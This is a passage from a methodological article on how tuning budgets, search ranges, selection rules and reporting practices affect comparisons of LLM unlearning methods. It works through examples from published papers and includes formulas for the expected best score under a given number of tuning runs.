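Tuning on a smaller model makes such a budget feasible but can distort the comparison. Yüce and colleagues ran 50 trials per method on Llama-3.2-1B, moved the best configuration to Llama-3.1-8B, and spent five more trials on the learning rate alone. For most methods, the other settings are loss weights and exponents, which may transfer well. RMU's best configuration used layer 4, which is a quarter of the way through the small model's 16 layers but an eighth of the way through the large model's 32. RMU did well anyway, but it was the method this shortcut was most likely to hurt.

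### What 27 trials covered in OpenUnlearning

Dorna and colleagues state that they gave each method 27 tuning trials, because tuning can greatly improve even simple baselines, as Wang and colleagues had found. The grids they list don't all contain 27 combinations:

| Method | Values listed | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, IdkNLL | 5 learning rates, 4 retain weights | 20 |
| SimNPO | 3 learning rates, 2 values of each of three other settings | 24 |
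| NPO, AltPO, IdkDPO | 3 learning rates, 3 retain weights, 3 values of $\beta$ | 27 |
| RMU | 3 learning rates, 3 steering strengths, 3 layers | 27 |
| UNDIAL | 3 learning rates, 3 retain weights, 3 values of $\beta$ | 27 |

The SimNPO entry lists the same setting twice with different values, and one of the two is presumably a misprint for another setting. Perhaps 27 was a maximum, or the list is incomplete.

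The seven runs missing from GradDiff's search probably didn't matter. In the earlier example, a search of 27 runs had a real gain of about 18 points, and a search of 20 would gain about 17. GradDiff also led on the tuning metric by more than 0.1 without the extra runs.

The values in the grids matter more than their number. Every method except UNDIAL had learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a fivefold range, with five values in that range for GradDiff and three for NPO. For SimNPO, Dorna and colleagues tried $\beta$ at 3.5 and 4.5. Yüce and colleagues, using the same benchmark, the same 1B model and an extended version of the same code, searched from 2 to 3. These ranges don't overlap, so the two papers rank SimNPO based on different values of $\beta$.

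NPO is a similar case. Dorna and colleagues searched only settings that weighted its retain term at most five times as heavily as its forget term. Yüce and colleagues selected a ratio of about 34 to 1 in their search. They optimized a different score, so this doesn't prove that the first grid was too small, but a reader told only that there were "27 trials per method" would have no reason to suspect that it might be.

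### The best value at the edge of the range

If a search picks the largest learning rate it was allowed to try, a larger one might have been better still. Any reader can make this check when a paper prints both the ranges and the chosen values, as Chew and colleagues do. On Qwen3-VL-8B, eight of the nine methods have a learning rate, and for six of those the chosen rate is the highest in the range. The table below lists these six with their averages over the six forget scores and the six retain scores:

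| Method | Highest rate tried, and chosen | Forget | Retain | Retain minus forget | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | $10^{-4}$ | 16.4 | 75.4 | 59.0 | 1 |
| GradDiff | $10^{-5}$ | 7.6 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 2 |
| IDK | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 35.8 | 67.2 | 31.4 | 3 |
| RMU | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 38.0 | 69.4 | 31.3 | 4 |
| KL Min | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 70.9 | 71.5 | 0.6 | 7 |
| NPO | $10^{-5}$ | 35.7 | 34.5 | −1.2 | 9 |
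| Model before unlearning | – | 73.0 | 71.5 | −1.5 | – |

The KL Min result on Qwen is the most doubtful. KL Min lowered the forget average by only two points and left the retain average unchanged, so the model had barely changed at the top of the search range. On LLaVA, the selected value was the highest in the range, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is more than twice the highest value tried on Qwen, and KL Min scored 34.0 and came third.

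A wider range could easily move KL Min up. LLMU, another variant of gradient ascent, is sixth with 1.2, so KL Min would overtake it by gaining a single point. MANU is fifth with 21.6. If KL Min did as well on Qwen at a higher rate as it did on LLaVA, it would come third. Because the models differ, it might also collapse at that rate. One or two extra runs would show which happens.

NPO's selected learning rate is also at the top of its search range, but a larger one would probably do more damage. Its retain average had already dropped from 71.5 to 34.5, in step with its forget average. On LLaVA, the range for NPO also went up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and the search chose $10^{-5}$.

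First place is less certain than it looks, because SCRUB and GradDiff are only five points apart and the chosen rate for each is at an edge of its range. SCRUB had lost no retained knowledge by this measure and still had forget-set knowledge to remove, so it may have been able to improve further. On LLaVA, five of the eight chosen rates are at the top of their ranges, and the rate for gradient ascent is at the bottom.

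The same check leaves open whether a wider search would have improved RMU's already strong result in the comparison by Yüce and colleagues, where it trailed ATWU by 5.8 points. RMU's selected layer was the lowest the search allowed. Its selected learning rate was $4.88 \times 10^{-5}$ on the small model, where the ceiling was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and $2.21 \times 10^{-4}$ on the large model, where the ceiling was $2.44 \times 10^{-4}$.

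When a paper also reports the next-best trials, the trend among them is more informative than the best trial's position in the search range. On RWKU, the three best trials for GradDiff had learning rates of 2.70 × 10⁻⁶, 1.90 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.18 × 10⁻⁶, with tuning scores of 0.313, 0.354 and 0.392 respectively. The scores kept rising as the learning rate approached the search's lower limit of 1 × 10⁻⁶, which suggests that GradDiff's best setting may lie below that limit.

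Ranges are better set by their effect on the model than by fixed numbers. At the low end of a suitable range, the forget score should barely differ from the original model's. At the high end, the retain score should have fallen below the minimum the comparison requires. A range that covers both failures probably contains the useful settings. KL Min's range on Qwen fails this test at the high end, while NPO's passes. The test applies equally to the new method and its rivals, and the team does not have to guess which numbers are equivalent for two different losses.

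### Grids, random draws and guided search

A grid search is easy to describe but wastes runs when some settings matter more than others. With three settings at three values each, 27 runs test only three learning rates. If the learning rate matters most and its best value lies between two grid points, all 27 runs miss it. Random draws from the same ranges would test 27 different learning rates in as many runs. Random search also makes unequal numbers of runs easier to correct, since a team can add ten draws for one method without redesigning a grid.

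Chew and colleagues varied one setting at a time, which takes less compute than testing every combination. They swept RMU's steering strength at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, then swept the learning rate at the strength they had chosen. The final configuration used a learning rate five times higher, so they never compared the other strengths at the rate they ended up using. This problem doesn't arise for a method with only a learning rate to set, such as GradDiff, because there are no combinations to miss.

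Guided search, usually called Bayesian optimization, uses the scores so far to choose which settings to try next, so it spends more of its runs near good ones. Yüce and colleagues used it for every method, and on TOFU they made the configuration recommended by each method's inventors the first trial. This precaution is sensible because a baseline's best tuning score then can't be lower than the score of its recommended configuration.

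A guided search optimizes its target more closely than a grid does, so a poor target does more harm. To save money, Yüce and colleagues tuned on a measure of word-for-word recall, the retain-set value minus the forget-set value, and kept the judge, which cost about 180 dollars per complete evaluation, for the final models. Their tuning measure ignored the quality of the model's other writing, so the search did not penalize the JensUn configuration that ruined it. On RWKU, with a much lower learning rate, JensUn kept a win rate of 46.5 percent. JensUn may have a setting on TOFU that forgets well and still writes normally, and a search with a minimum for fluency would have favored it.

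Suppose a team has enough compute for 40 runs per method. It could use the first eight to test learning rates, each three times the last, which covers a factor of more than 2,000 and shows where both kinds of failure occur. It could then try 27 random configurations, varying all the settings but keeping the learning rate between those two points, and use the last five runs to repeat the leading configurations with new seeds. If the best configuration is still at the edge of the search range, the team extends the range and gives every method the same number of additional runs. The new method follows the same schedule from the start, including the learning-rate sweep, even though its developers already know roughly which settings work.

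That knowledge remains an advantage, since the method's developers will have designed the method and its tuning ranges around the benchmark they used. The cleanest remedy is to freeze the method and repeat the whole comparison on a model and forget set that nobody used during development. If that isn't possible, the paper can at least report how many runs went into developing the method.

### Methods with many settings

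Equal numbers of runs favour methods with few settings. Suppose that for each setting a third of its range works well, and that a configuration is good only if all its settings are. A method with two settings then has good configurations in one ninth of its search space, and 27 random draws will hit at least one with a probability of

$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{27} \approx 0.96.$$

With four settings, the good region shrinks to one part in 81, and the probability drops to 0.29. The second method would need about 256 draws to have the same chance as the first. Yüce and colleagues raise this concern about comparisons of RMU, SimNPO and SatImp, which have several interacting settings, with GradDiff and JensUn, which have very few.

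A method should not get a larger tuning budget for each extra setting. At the rate in this example, every added setting would triple the number of runs, so a complicated method could receive almost unlimited tuning, which a real user with a deadline would not give it. Good default values are a better solution. If the inventors of the four-setting method can fix two of the settings in advance, using other models and data, then the method can be compared fairly on an equal budget.

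A team that still suspects the budget is too small to show that a method is good can extend the search for that method alone and label the result as an extension. The objection that equal budgets handicap complicated methods no longer matters if such a method wins with the same number of runs as the others. If it wins only after 256 runs, the result is still useful, but the claim should include the number of runs.

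The opposite objection is that a method deserves credit for working without much tuning, and that a large equal budget hides this advantage by tuning every method fully. Bu and colleagues present ease of tuning as one of NGDiff's advantages. With a fixed learning rate of $10^{-5}$, NGDiff failed to forget, and with $10^{-4}$ its retain score fell from 100 percent to about 50 percent. With the automatic learning rate, it forgot nearly everything and kept a utility of about 0.75.

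In Bu and colleagues' main results on Phi-1.5, only NGDiff seems to have used the automatic learning rate, since the rivals' scores match those from runs without it. That is a fair test of the whole method, which can include its own way of setting the learning rate just as it can include its own stopping rule. To measure what the gradient formula contributes, Bu and colleagues also ran every method with the automatic rate. In the table below, memorization is the overlap with the forgotten text, and LossNorm is a method that scales the two losses instead of the two gradients.

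| Method | Memorization, fixed rate | Memorization, automatic | Utility, fixed rate | Utility, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGDiff | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| LossNorm | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff, retain weight 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| GradDiff, retain weight 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

NGDiff forgets far more than LossNorm with or without the automatic learning rate, so the automatic rate does not explain that advantage of its formula. NGDiff's slight lead in utility does depend on the automatic rate. GradDiff lost much of its utility when it was given the automatic rate, so adding a new method's component to a baseline does not always help the baseline. The comparison should use whichever version of the baseline, with or without the component, scores better on the tuning data.

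GradDiff's retain weight also needed a finer search. A weight of 0.9 preserved utility but forgot little, while 0.5 did the reverse. On Phi-1.5, Bu and colleagues plotted a run at 0.7, which forgot but lost too much utility. Their results table for Llama-2-7B has the same gap between 0.5 and 0.9. Yüce and colleagues, searching on TOFU with a different model, chose weights equivalent to 0.87. A method that sets its own balance is convenient because it avoids the runs needed to find that value. But a comparison that stops at three values can't distinguish a method that is easier to tune from one that is better when tuned.

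A claim that a method is easy to tune needs a separate test. The fairest test runs every method, including the new one, on an unfamiliar model, using settings fixed beforehand on other models, without any search on that model. Published defaults are a legitimate baseline in this test because the new method is also limited to its defaults.

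## Reporting a sweep without showing only its best point

When a team gives every method the same search budget, it has a full set of scored runs for each, but most papers report only one run per method. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. About three quarters gave at least some of the best-performing settings, but only 10 percent gave the number of tuning runs and 8 percent gave the ranges searched.

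### What one row leaves out

Suppose the Fade paper reports a score of 52 for its method and 50 for the baseline, where the score is retain accuracy minus forget accuracy. These numbers do not show how many runs it took to get each score.

| Method | Printed score | Runs | Average best score from four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fade | 52 | 40 | 30 |
| Baseline | 50 | 4 | 50 |

Fade's lead could come from the method or from its 36 extra runs. If the baseline had won with its four runs, the result would have been easier to interpret because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, giving the winner more runs would not have changed the conclusion.

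The row also omits how typical the best run is. Suppose the baseline now gets 40 runs too.

| Method | Best | Median | Runs above 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fade | 52 | 11 | 4 of 40 |
| Baseline | 51 | 44 | 33 of 40 |

Fade still wins the printed comparison by a point, although its median is 33 points lower.

If a paper covers several data sets, a different configuration may have won on each.

| Learning rate | Authors | News | Books | Average |
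|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 55 | 20 | 31 | 35 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 38 | 49 | 30 | 39 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 12 | 33 | 50 | 32 |
| Printed row | 55 | 49 | 50 | 51 |

The printed average of 51 applies to a user who can tune the method for each deletion request. A user who needs one fixed setting can expect at most 39.

The worst case is a row whose columns come from different runs on the same data set.

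| Run | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Privacy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 51 | 30 |
| B | 35 | 82 | 22 |
| C | 29 | 70 | 4 |
| Printed row | 12 | 82 | 4 |

Lower is better for forget accuracy and the privacy gap. The printed scores come from different runs, and no single model has all of them. The paper can prevent readers from thinking one does by giving each row a run number and taking every column from that run.

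### Fixing the rule before the final test

A team that writes its selection rule after seeing the test scores can choose a rule that favors its own method, even without meaning to. It should write and date the rule before seeing those scores. The rule has to specify the validation data, the score, the minimum retention, how to break ties, the number of seeds, and what the team will report if no configuration qualifies. The team then applies the rule and runs the final test once.

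Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, worked this way with thresholds for success. They fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 records, unlearned 200 of them, and required each resulting checkpoint to meet four conditions:

- A membership-inference attack has an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.
- The loss on the forget set moves at least half as far as retraining moves it, and the loss on the retain set moves by no more than a fifth of that distance.
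- Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by at most 10 percent on retained and on held-out text.
- The training run has no numerical failure.

They set these limits after exploratory work but before the confirmatory runs, and used the same ones for every data set. They trained with three seeds. A configuration passes if all three checkpoints meet every condition, fails if none does, and is inconclusive otherwise.

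On the only pairing of data and model where the methods could be judged, no configuration of a GradDiff-type method, NPO with retain training, or SCRUB passed. Exact retraining passed with all three seeds, so the conditions could be met. A looser rule written afterwards could easily have produced a winner, because four of the seven settings in the main sweep of the GradDiff-type method had an average AUC inside the chance band, even though their perplexity on retained text had risen at least twelvefold.

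Applying the fixed rule also revealed a problem with averages. At one learning rate, the averages over three seeds met the limits for both loss movement and perplexity, but only one of the three checkpoints met both, and none passed the attack test. Like the invented row assembled from runs A, B and C, the averages combined results from different models and did not describe any one of them.

Gulati and Wunder label that learning rate as post-hoc because they added it later. They used the same label when the retrained model itself failed the attack test on another data set, with an AUC of 0.257. They rejected the comparison rather than widen the band, then tried a better-matched group of unseen records and got 0.523. Fixing limits early shows readers that nobody moved them to rescue a result, but it doesn't make the limits correct. Gulati and Wunder describe theirs as engineering tolerances,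 and another team could defend a perplexity limit of 15 percent.

### Showing every run and repeating the chosen one

The simplest way to show a sweep is to plot every configuration as a point, with forget accuracy on one axis and retain accuracy on the other. Each method gets its own colour, failed runs stay in the plot, and a ring marks the configuration chosen by the selection rule. A reader who wants to keep 95 percent of the knowledge the model should retain can then find the best point at that level, even if the team chose 85 percent.

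Some papers draw only the frontier, the line through the points that no other run beats on both axes. The frontier is a selection of the best runs, so a method tends to have a better frontier with 40 runs than with four. Plotting all the points shows how many runs each frontier was selected from.

The team then repeats the chosen configuration with new seeds, preferably starting from different trained models, and applies its stopping rule afresh each time. It leaves the original run out of the average because that run won partly by luck. Suppose five repeats of Fade's best configuration score 40, 44, 46, 49 and 51. Their mean is 46 and their standard deviation is 4.3, so the 95 percent interval for the mean is

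$$46 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{4.3}{\sqrt{5}} = 46 \pm 5.3,$$

or about 41 to 51. The printed 52 lies just above it.

This interval covers variation between runs but not the choice of questions, since all five models answered the same ones. To cover both, the team can repeatedly sample runs and questions at random, with replacement, and recompute the mean each time. To compare two methods, it should do this for the difference between their scores, using the same questions for both, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

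### How the best score grows with the number of runs

Plotting points shows the whole sweep but doesn't directly tell a reader with money for three runs what to expect. Dodge and colleagues estimate this from runs the team has already done. Suppose the team tried $B$ random configurations. The best of $n$ new ones is at most $v$ only if all $n$ are, so its probability of being at most $v$ is $P(V \le v)^n$, where $V$ is the score of one random configuration. The expected best score is then approximately

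$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left[\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right],$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the share of the $B$ runs that meet the condition. If all the scores differ, the $j$-th lowest gets the weight $(j/B)^n - ((j-1)/B)^n$.

Take five random runs of each method, with validation scores of 38, 40, 41, 42 and 44 for the baseline and 6, 12, 24, 42 and 60 for Fade. For a budget of two runs, the weights are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, each divided by 25. Fade's expected best score is

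$$\frac{6 + 36 + 120 + 294 + 540}{25} = 39.8,$$

and the baseline's is 42.1. The same calculation for other budgets gives the second and third columns below.

| Budget | Baseline | Fade | Baseline, unbiased | Fade, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 41.0 | 28.8 | 41.0 | 28.8 |
| 2 runs | 42.1 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| 3 runs | 42.7 | 46.1 | 43.1 | 51.0 |
| 5 runs | 43.3 | 52.6 | 44.0 | 60.0 |

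The baseline is better for one run, and Fade is better for three or more. A table of best scores would have shown only 60 and 44.

The last two columns use a correction from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which proved that the original formula underestimates on average because it can count the same run twice in a budget of $n$. The corrected formula considers only sets of $n$ different runs and gives the $j$-th lowest score the weight $\binom{j-1}{n-1}/\binom{B}{n}$. In the example, this puts Fade slightly ahead at two runs. In a simulation based on real tuning results, with 25 runs per model, the original formula on average ranked the worse of two networks first for budgets of 20 to 25.

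The unbiased version isn't always the better guide, though, because its estimates can vary more from one sweep to the next. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. The versions differ little when the sweep is much larger than the budget, so a team with 50 runs could safely plot budgets up to about ten. For error bars, Tang and colleagues found that the usual resampling method, applied to 50 runs, gave 95 percent intervals that contained the true expected best only about 70 percent of the time for a budget of 20.

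The winner can depend on the tuning budget in real comparisons too. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a sentiment task. The best validation accuracy was 39.8 percent for logistic regression and 40.5 percent for the network, so a table of best results would rank the network first. But logistic regression did better on average for budgets of up to about ten runs.

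The formula assumes that every run is an independent random draw from the same ranges, so it doesn't apply to a guided search. The curve also depends on the ranges. A team that knows where its method works can choose a narrow range there, which raises the left end of that method's curve.

For unlearning, a run that misses the minimum retention should get the original model's score, since a user would reject the run and keep the original. The curve also partly reflects luck on the validation questions. To remove this effect, the team can still sort the runs by validation score but apply the weights to their test scores. The result estimates the test score of the run that a user with $n$ tries would choose.

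### Comparing methods at the same retention

A method that forgets more but retains less than its rival can't be ranked without a decision about the exchange rate. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, avoid the decision by bringing every method to about the same level of retention and then comparing only the forgetting. They do this after training, by averaging the weights of the original and the unlearned model:

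$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original model and at $\alpha = 1$ the unlearned one. For each unlearned model they look for the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixture keeps a share $\tau$ of the original retain score:

$$\alpha^* = \max\{\alpha : \text{ES}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_\alpha) \ge \tau\,\text{ES}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_{\text{original}})\}.$$

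Extraction strength (ES) is one minus the smallest share of an answer that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word, so a high value means the model has strongly memorized the answer. The retain score falls fairly steadily as $\alpha$ rises, so they find $\alpha^*$ by repeatedly halving the interval. This takes some extra testing but no training.

The unlearned Llama-2-7B models on TOFU's ten-author forget set show why this is useful. Before calibration, the KL variant had a forget score of zero and a retain score of 0.20, while NPO had a forget score of 0.09 and a retain score of 0.50. After calibration, both had a retain score of 0.72, and the forget score was 0.095 for the KL variant and 0.110 for NPO. The table gives the calibrated forget scores for Phi-1.5 (target $\tau = 0.95$) and Llama-2-7B (target $\tau = 0.90$) on forget sets of 1, 5 and 10 percent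 of the data.

| Method | Phi, 1% | Phi, 5% | Phi, 10% | Llama, 1% | Llama, 5% | Llama, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GradDiff | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| KL variant | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
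| NPO | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GradDiff and the KL variant, with a tuned retain weight, could compete with NPO and RMU, the newest methods of 2024. The Llama results support this, since one of the two older methods has the lowest forget score on every forget set. The older methods do less well on Phi, where they barely improve on the original model on the 10 percent forget set. RMU's poor results may also reflect its settings. Yüce and colleagues later ranked a tuned RMU far above NPO, though on a different metric.

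Dorna and colleagues object that the calibration relies on extraction strength alone, for both forgetting and retention. Although extraction strength ranked first of 12 metrics in their own test of whether metrics detect knowledge and stay stable after the model is compressed or retrained, it always rewards more forgetting, so it can't detect over-unlearning. It also gives a perfect score to a model that answers questions about the forgotten authors with gibberish. They admit that their own benchmark has similar limitations, to a lesser degree.

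The stopping point still matters after calibration. For the KL variant on Llama with the 5 percent forget set, training for three epochs before mixing gave a forget score of 0.005, while training for five gave 0.095 and a slightly lower retain score. Mixing repaired the damage from the longer run but brought back some of the unwanted knowledge.

### Which data set the mixing weight and the configurations

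Wang and colleagues excluded 400 retained examples from unlearning to use for evaluation, but they describe no separate validation split. The chosen rows in their tuning tables match the main results exactly, so they appear to have selected both the mixing weights and the configurations on the same data they used for the reported results.

This matters less for the mixing weight, because the rule for choosing it uses only retain scores. But the search chose the weight to bring the reported retain score to a target, so only retain questions not used in the search could show whether the model kept 90 percent.

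The search also sometimes missed its target. On Llama, the target was 90 percent of the original retain score, or 0.745, but the calibrated scores range from 0.70 to 0.79, possibly because the published algorithm returns the last $\alpha$ it tried even if that one failed the test. When gradient ascent won on Phi at 10 percent, it kept only 86 percent of the original retain score, below the target of 95 percent.

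The choice of configurations is selection leakage, because it used the reported forget scores. The tuning tables list eight runs per forget set for GradDiff, eight for the KL variant, 18 for NPO and 21 for RMU, and none for the other two methods. Wang and colleagues limited the effect by using one retain weight per method for both models and all three forget sets, so a lucky score in one column could not settle the choice. That decision also affects the ranking, as the results for Llama at 5 percent show:

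| Method | Forget score with the shared retain weight | Forget score with the best retain weight for this forget set |
|---|---|---|
| KL variant | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| NPO | 0.110 | 0.044 |
| GradDiff | 0.339 | 0.090 |

All of these models have retain scores between 0.72 and 0.75. The KL variant ranks first of the three when they share a weight and last when each uses its own best weight. Readers can check this because the paper reports every configuration.

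Elsewhere the paper does combine different settings in one row. In its test of early stopping for the KL variant, it reports results after three epochs on the 1 percent forget set, two on the 5 percent set and one on the 10 percent set. The scores on Llama were 0.10, 0.02 and 0.22, compared with 0.05, 0.10 and 0.28 for the usual five epochs. Mixing settings doesn't change the conclusion here, because three epochs throughout would have given 0.10, 0.01 and 0.25.

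The columns for original and reworded questions may come from different mixtures too. For GradDiff with a retain weight of 4, on Llama at 1 percent, the retain score for the original wording fell from 0.828 to 0.766, while the score for reworded questions stayed at exactly 0.5302. Several other rows have the same unchanged figure. This would be unlikely if each pair of scores came from one model, but a separate $\alpha$ for each wording would explain it.

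Runs repeated with the same settings give some idea of how much the scores vary. Two tuning tables list NPO on Llama at 5 percent with the same two settings, but one gives a forget score of 0.497 and the other 0.606. The KL variant's winning score of 0.095 is also uncertain. Its stated batch size (the number of examples per training step) was 16, but the batch-size experiment lists 0.518 for 16, with a somewhat higher retain score. Either the main run used another batch size or the result is very unstable. On the other two Llama forget sets, the older methods lead NPO by more than the gap between the two NPO runs, except for the KL variant at 10 percent. KL and NPO differ by only 0.015 at 5 percent, so their order there means very little.

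Calibrating to a single $\tau$ still shows only one point of the tradeoff. Wang and colleagues state that the ranking stays the same for other values, but on Llama, the order of gradient ascent and NPO reverses. Their forget scores are 0.16 and 0.28 at $\tau = 0.6$, and 0.70 and 0.12 at $\tau = 0.9$. Part of the reversal arises because NPO kept more than the required 60 percent at $\tau = 0.6$, so the two methods were not at equal retention. A team that adopts the calibration can choose the configuration and $\alpha$ on validation questions, report the forget and retention scores on fresh ones, and plot the forget score for values of $\tau$ from 0.6 to 0.95.

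## Checking a published comparison

A reader who can't rerun a sweep can still learn a good deal about it from the paper, its appendix and its code. The check has six steps:

1. Find the selection rule for configurations and checkpoints.
2. Find the data and the score that the rule used.
3. Count the configurations and checkpoints each method had, including the new method.
4. Compare the chosen values with the ends of the ranges searched.
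5. Find out whether the team ran the baselines itself or copied their scores.
6. Compare the claimed lead with the gain that search alone could produce.

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 serve as examples. They are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often each problem occurs in the field. A missing detail doesn't prove a flaw, because a team may have chosen its settings carefully but described the process only briefly.

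### Finding the rule and its data

Selection rules are often in an appendix on hyperparameters or implementation. Searching the document for "best", "selected", "grid", "sweep", "checkpoint" and "validation" finds them faster than reading from the start. In released code, the script that launches the sweep and the configuration file that specifies the evaluation data are the useful files. If the default values in the code differ from the paper's, the published numbers may come from another run.

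Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, argue that lowering the probability of an unwanted answer tends to raise the probability of its paraphrases. Their two methods, BS-T and BS-S, therefore also suppress the alternatives the model is most confident in. BS-T suppresses individual tokens, and BS-S suppresses whole answers sampled from the model. They chose each configuration by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, which is also the headline score in their TOFU results. Their description of the tuning doesn't mention a validation split.

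In their sweep plot, the best BS-T setting for Llama-3.1-8B on the twenty-author forget set scores 0.63, the same as in the results table. The team therefore probably chose the setting and reported its score using the same questions. Dorna and colleagues' argument for tuning on a known forget set would justify this for the forgetting half of the score, but not for the utility half.

A measure not used in the tuning could make up for this, and Li and colleagues include one. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the answers for naturalness and for similarity to the forgotten answer, and they report that their methods rate higher on both. But their published instructions to the judge define a similarity of 5 as identical meaning, which would be a failure to forget. They may have reversed the scale before plotting. Until someone confirms that, the similarity ratings only weakly support the ranking.

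In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) make a model unlearn facts taken from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations such as "capital of". They train only on direct questions and keep reworded questions, reversed questions and questions that chain two or three facts for evaluation, which is a good way to test whether the fact itself is gone. They pick the learning rate with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting and locality, where locality is how well the model still answers unrelated questions about the same subject. They don't specify which question types they used to measure forgetting when making this choice, so the questions they kept out of training may still have guided it.

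Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, most clearly separate the test used to choose checkpoints from the test they report, which greatly reduces the room for lucky selection. They tested three existing methods by unlearning facts about Elon Musk. For each method, they chose the checkpoint that erased the most facts while keeping perplexity on general text below 100. They then scored it on multiple-choice questions that describe Musk without naming him. Qwen3-8B still answered 58 to 69 percent of these correctly, and wrote his name in its reasoning about nine times out of ten.

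They did, however, select the questions, keeping only those that the original model had answered correctly by identifying Musk, so its score is 100 percent by construction. Some of those correct answers were probably luck, and any altered model would lose a few of them. This makes forgetting look more complete than it is, which works against their conclusion that the knowledge survives. All the Qwen percentages are consistent with a set of 77 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5.5 points. That is precise enough to show that much of the knowledge remains, but not to rank the three methods.

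Maharjan and Liu's perplexity limit needs more caution. Llama-3-8B started at 4.7, so a limit of 100 allows a 21-fold increase, whereas Gulati and Wunder allowed 10 percent. A rule that maximizes erasure under such a loose limit will tend to pick damaged models. The chosen Llama checkpoints had perplexities of 27 to 82 and scored only 37 to 52 percent on questions about related people. Maharjan and Liu conclude that Llama forgets only through general damage, but their selection rule favoured damaged checkpoints. Their appendix includes the grid results, so a reader can see which checkpoint a tighter limit would pick.

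### Counting the settings

If a paper lists its tuning grids, the reader can multiply them out to count the settings for each method. Li and colleagues list 7 settings for GradDiff, 12 for NPO, 18 for WGA (gradient ascent with a weight on each token), 20 for SimNPO, 21 for RMU, and 25 each for BS-T and BS-S. They list none for gradient ascent, but this doesn't affect the ranking because they use it only to illustrate a collapsed model, which answers every question by repeating the word "always".

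The real count for BS-S is probably 50. BS-S uses the BS-T loss, and its own grid doesn't cover the two BS-T settings, so their values presumably come from the BS-T sweep. On MUSE, the team also picked from ten checkpoints per run. If the same grids applied there, NPO had 120 candidates and BS-S had at least 250.

None of these counts includes the learning rate, which was $10^{-5}$ for every method on TOFU. Chew and colleagues found that using a shared learning rate can determine which method wins. The RMU grid also starts at layer 6 of a 16-layer model, while Yüce and colleagues, using a different score, selected layer 4. The search may therefore have missed RMU's best setting, even though RMU had more runs than any other baseline here.

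In the earlier formula, $m(K)$ is 1.63 for 12 runs, 1.97 for 25 and 2.25 for 50, so using 25 to 50 runs instead of 12 raises the expected best score by 0.34 to 0.62 standard deviations. On Llama-3.1-8B with twenty authors, BS-S scores 0.64 and NPO 0.63. If scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.03, the extra runs alone would produce a lead of 0.01 to 0.02, so this result doesn't show which method is better. BS-S also leads every baseline in the other eight combinations of model size and forget set, by 0.01 to 0.06, which makes the overall ranking more convincing than this one column.

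Sometimes a reader can count the settings tried for the baselines but not for the proposed method. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a copy of the model that spreads its attention more evenly over the preceding words, then train the original to imitate that copy on the forget set. A temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the attention is spread. On TOFU, they ran the rival methods at published settings. On a set of real people, they tried six settings per baseline, combining two run lengths with three learning rates.

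Their own method, ASU, has a sensible procedure for choosing the temperature. They raise it until the copy of the model starts to produce gibberish, then narrow the range using the probability the copy assigns to the forget-set answers. These steps come before any unlearning run and need no benchmark score. They then use a "greedy search" to find the best value in each scenario, but they don't define "best".

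The paper describes no search for the weight on ASU's forget loss, which is 0.1 on TOFU, 0.05 for the real people, 0.3 or 0.4 on MUSE's news data and 0.001 on the Harry Potter books. These values differ by up to a factor of 400, so someone probably tuned them. Each baseline was given six settings, but we don't know how many were tried for ASU.

A check can also count in a team's favour. ASU used a temperature of 2.3 on TOFU, and Zare Zade and colleagues later published a sweep from 2.0 to 3.0 on the ten-author forget set. Temperatures of 2.6 and 2.8 gave higher average scores than the reported run. If the team had picked the temperature by that score, it would have reported one of those two temperatures.

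Yüce and colleagues are the easiest to check on this step, since they gave every method the same 50 trials.

### Chosen values at the edge

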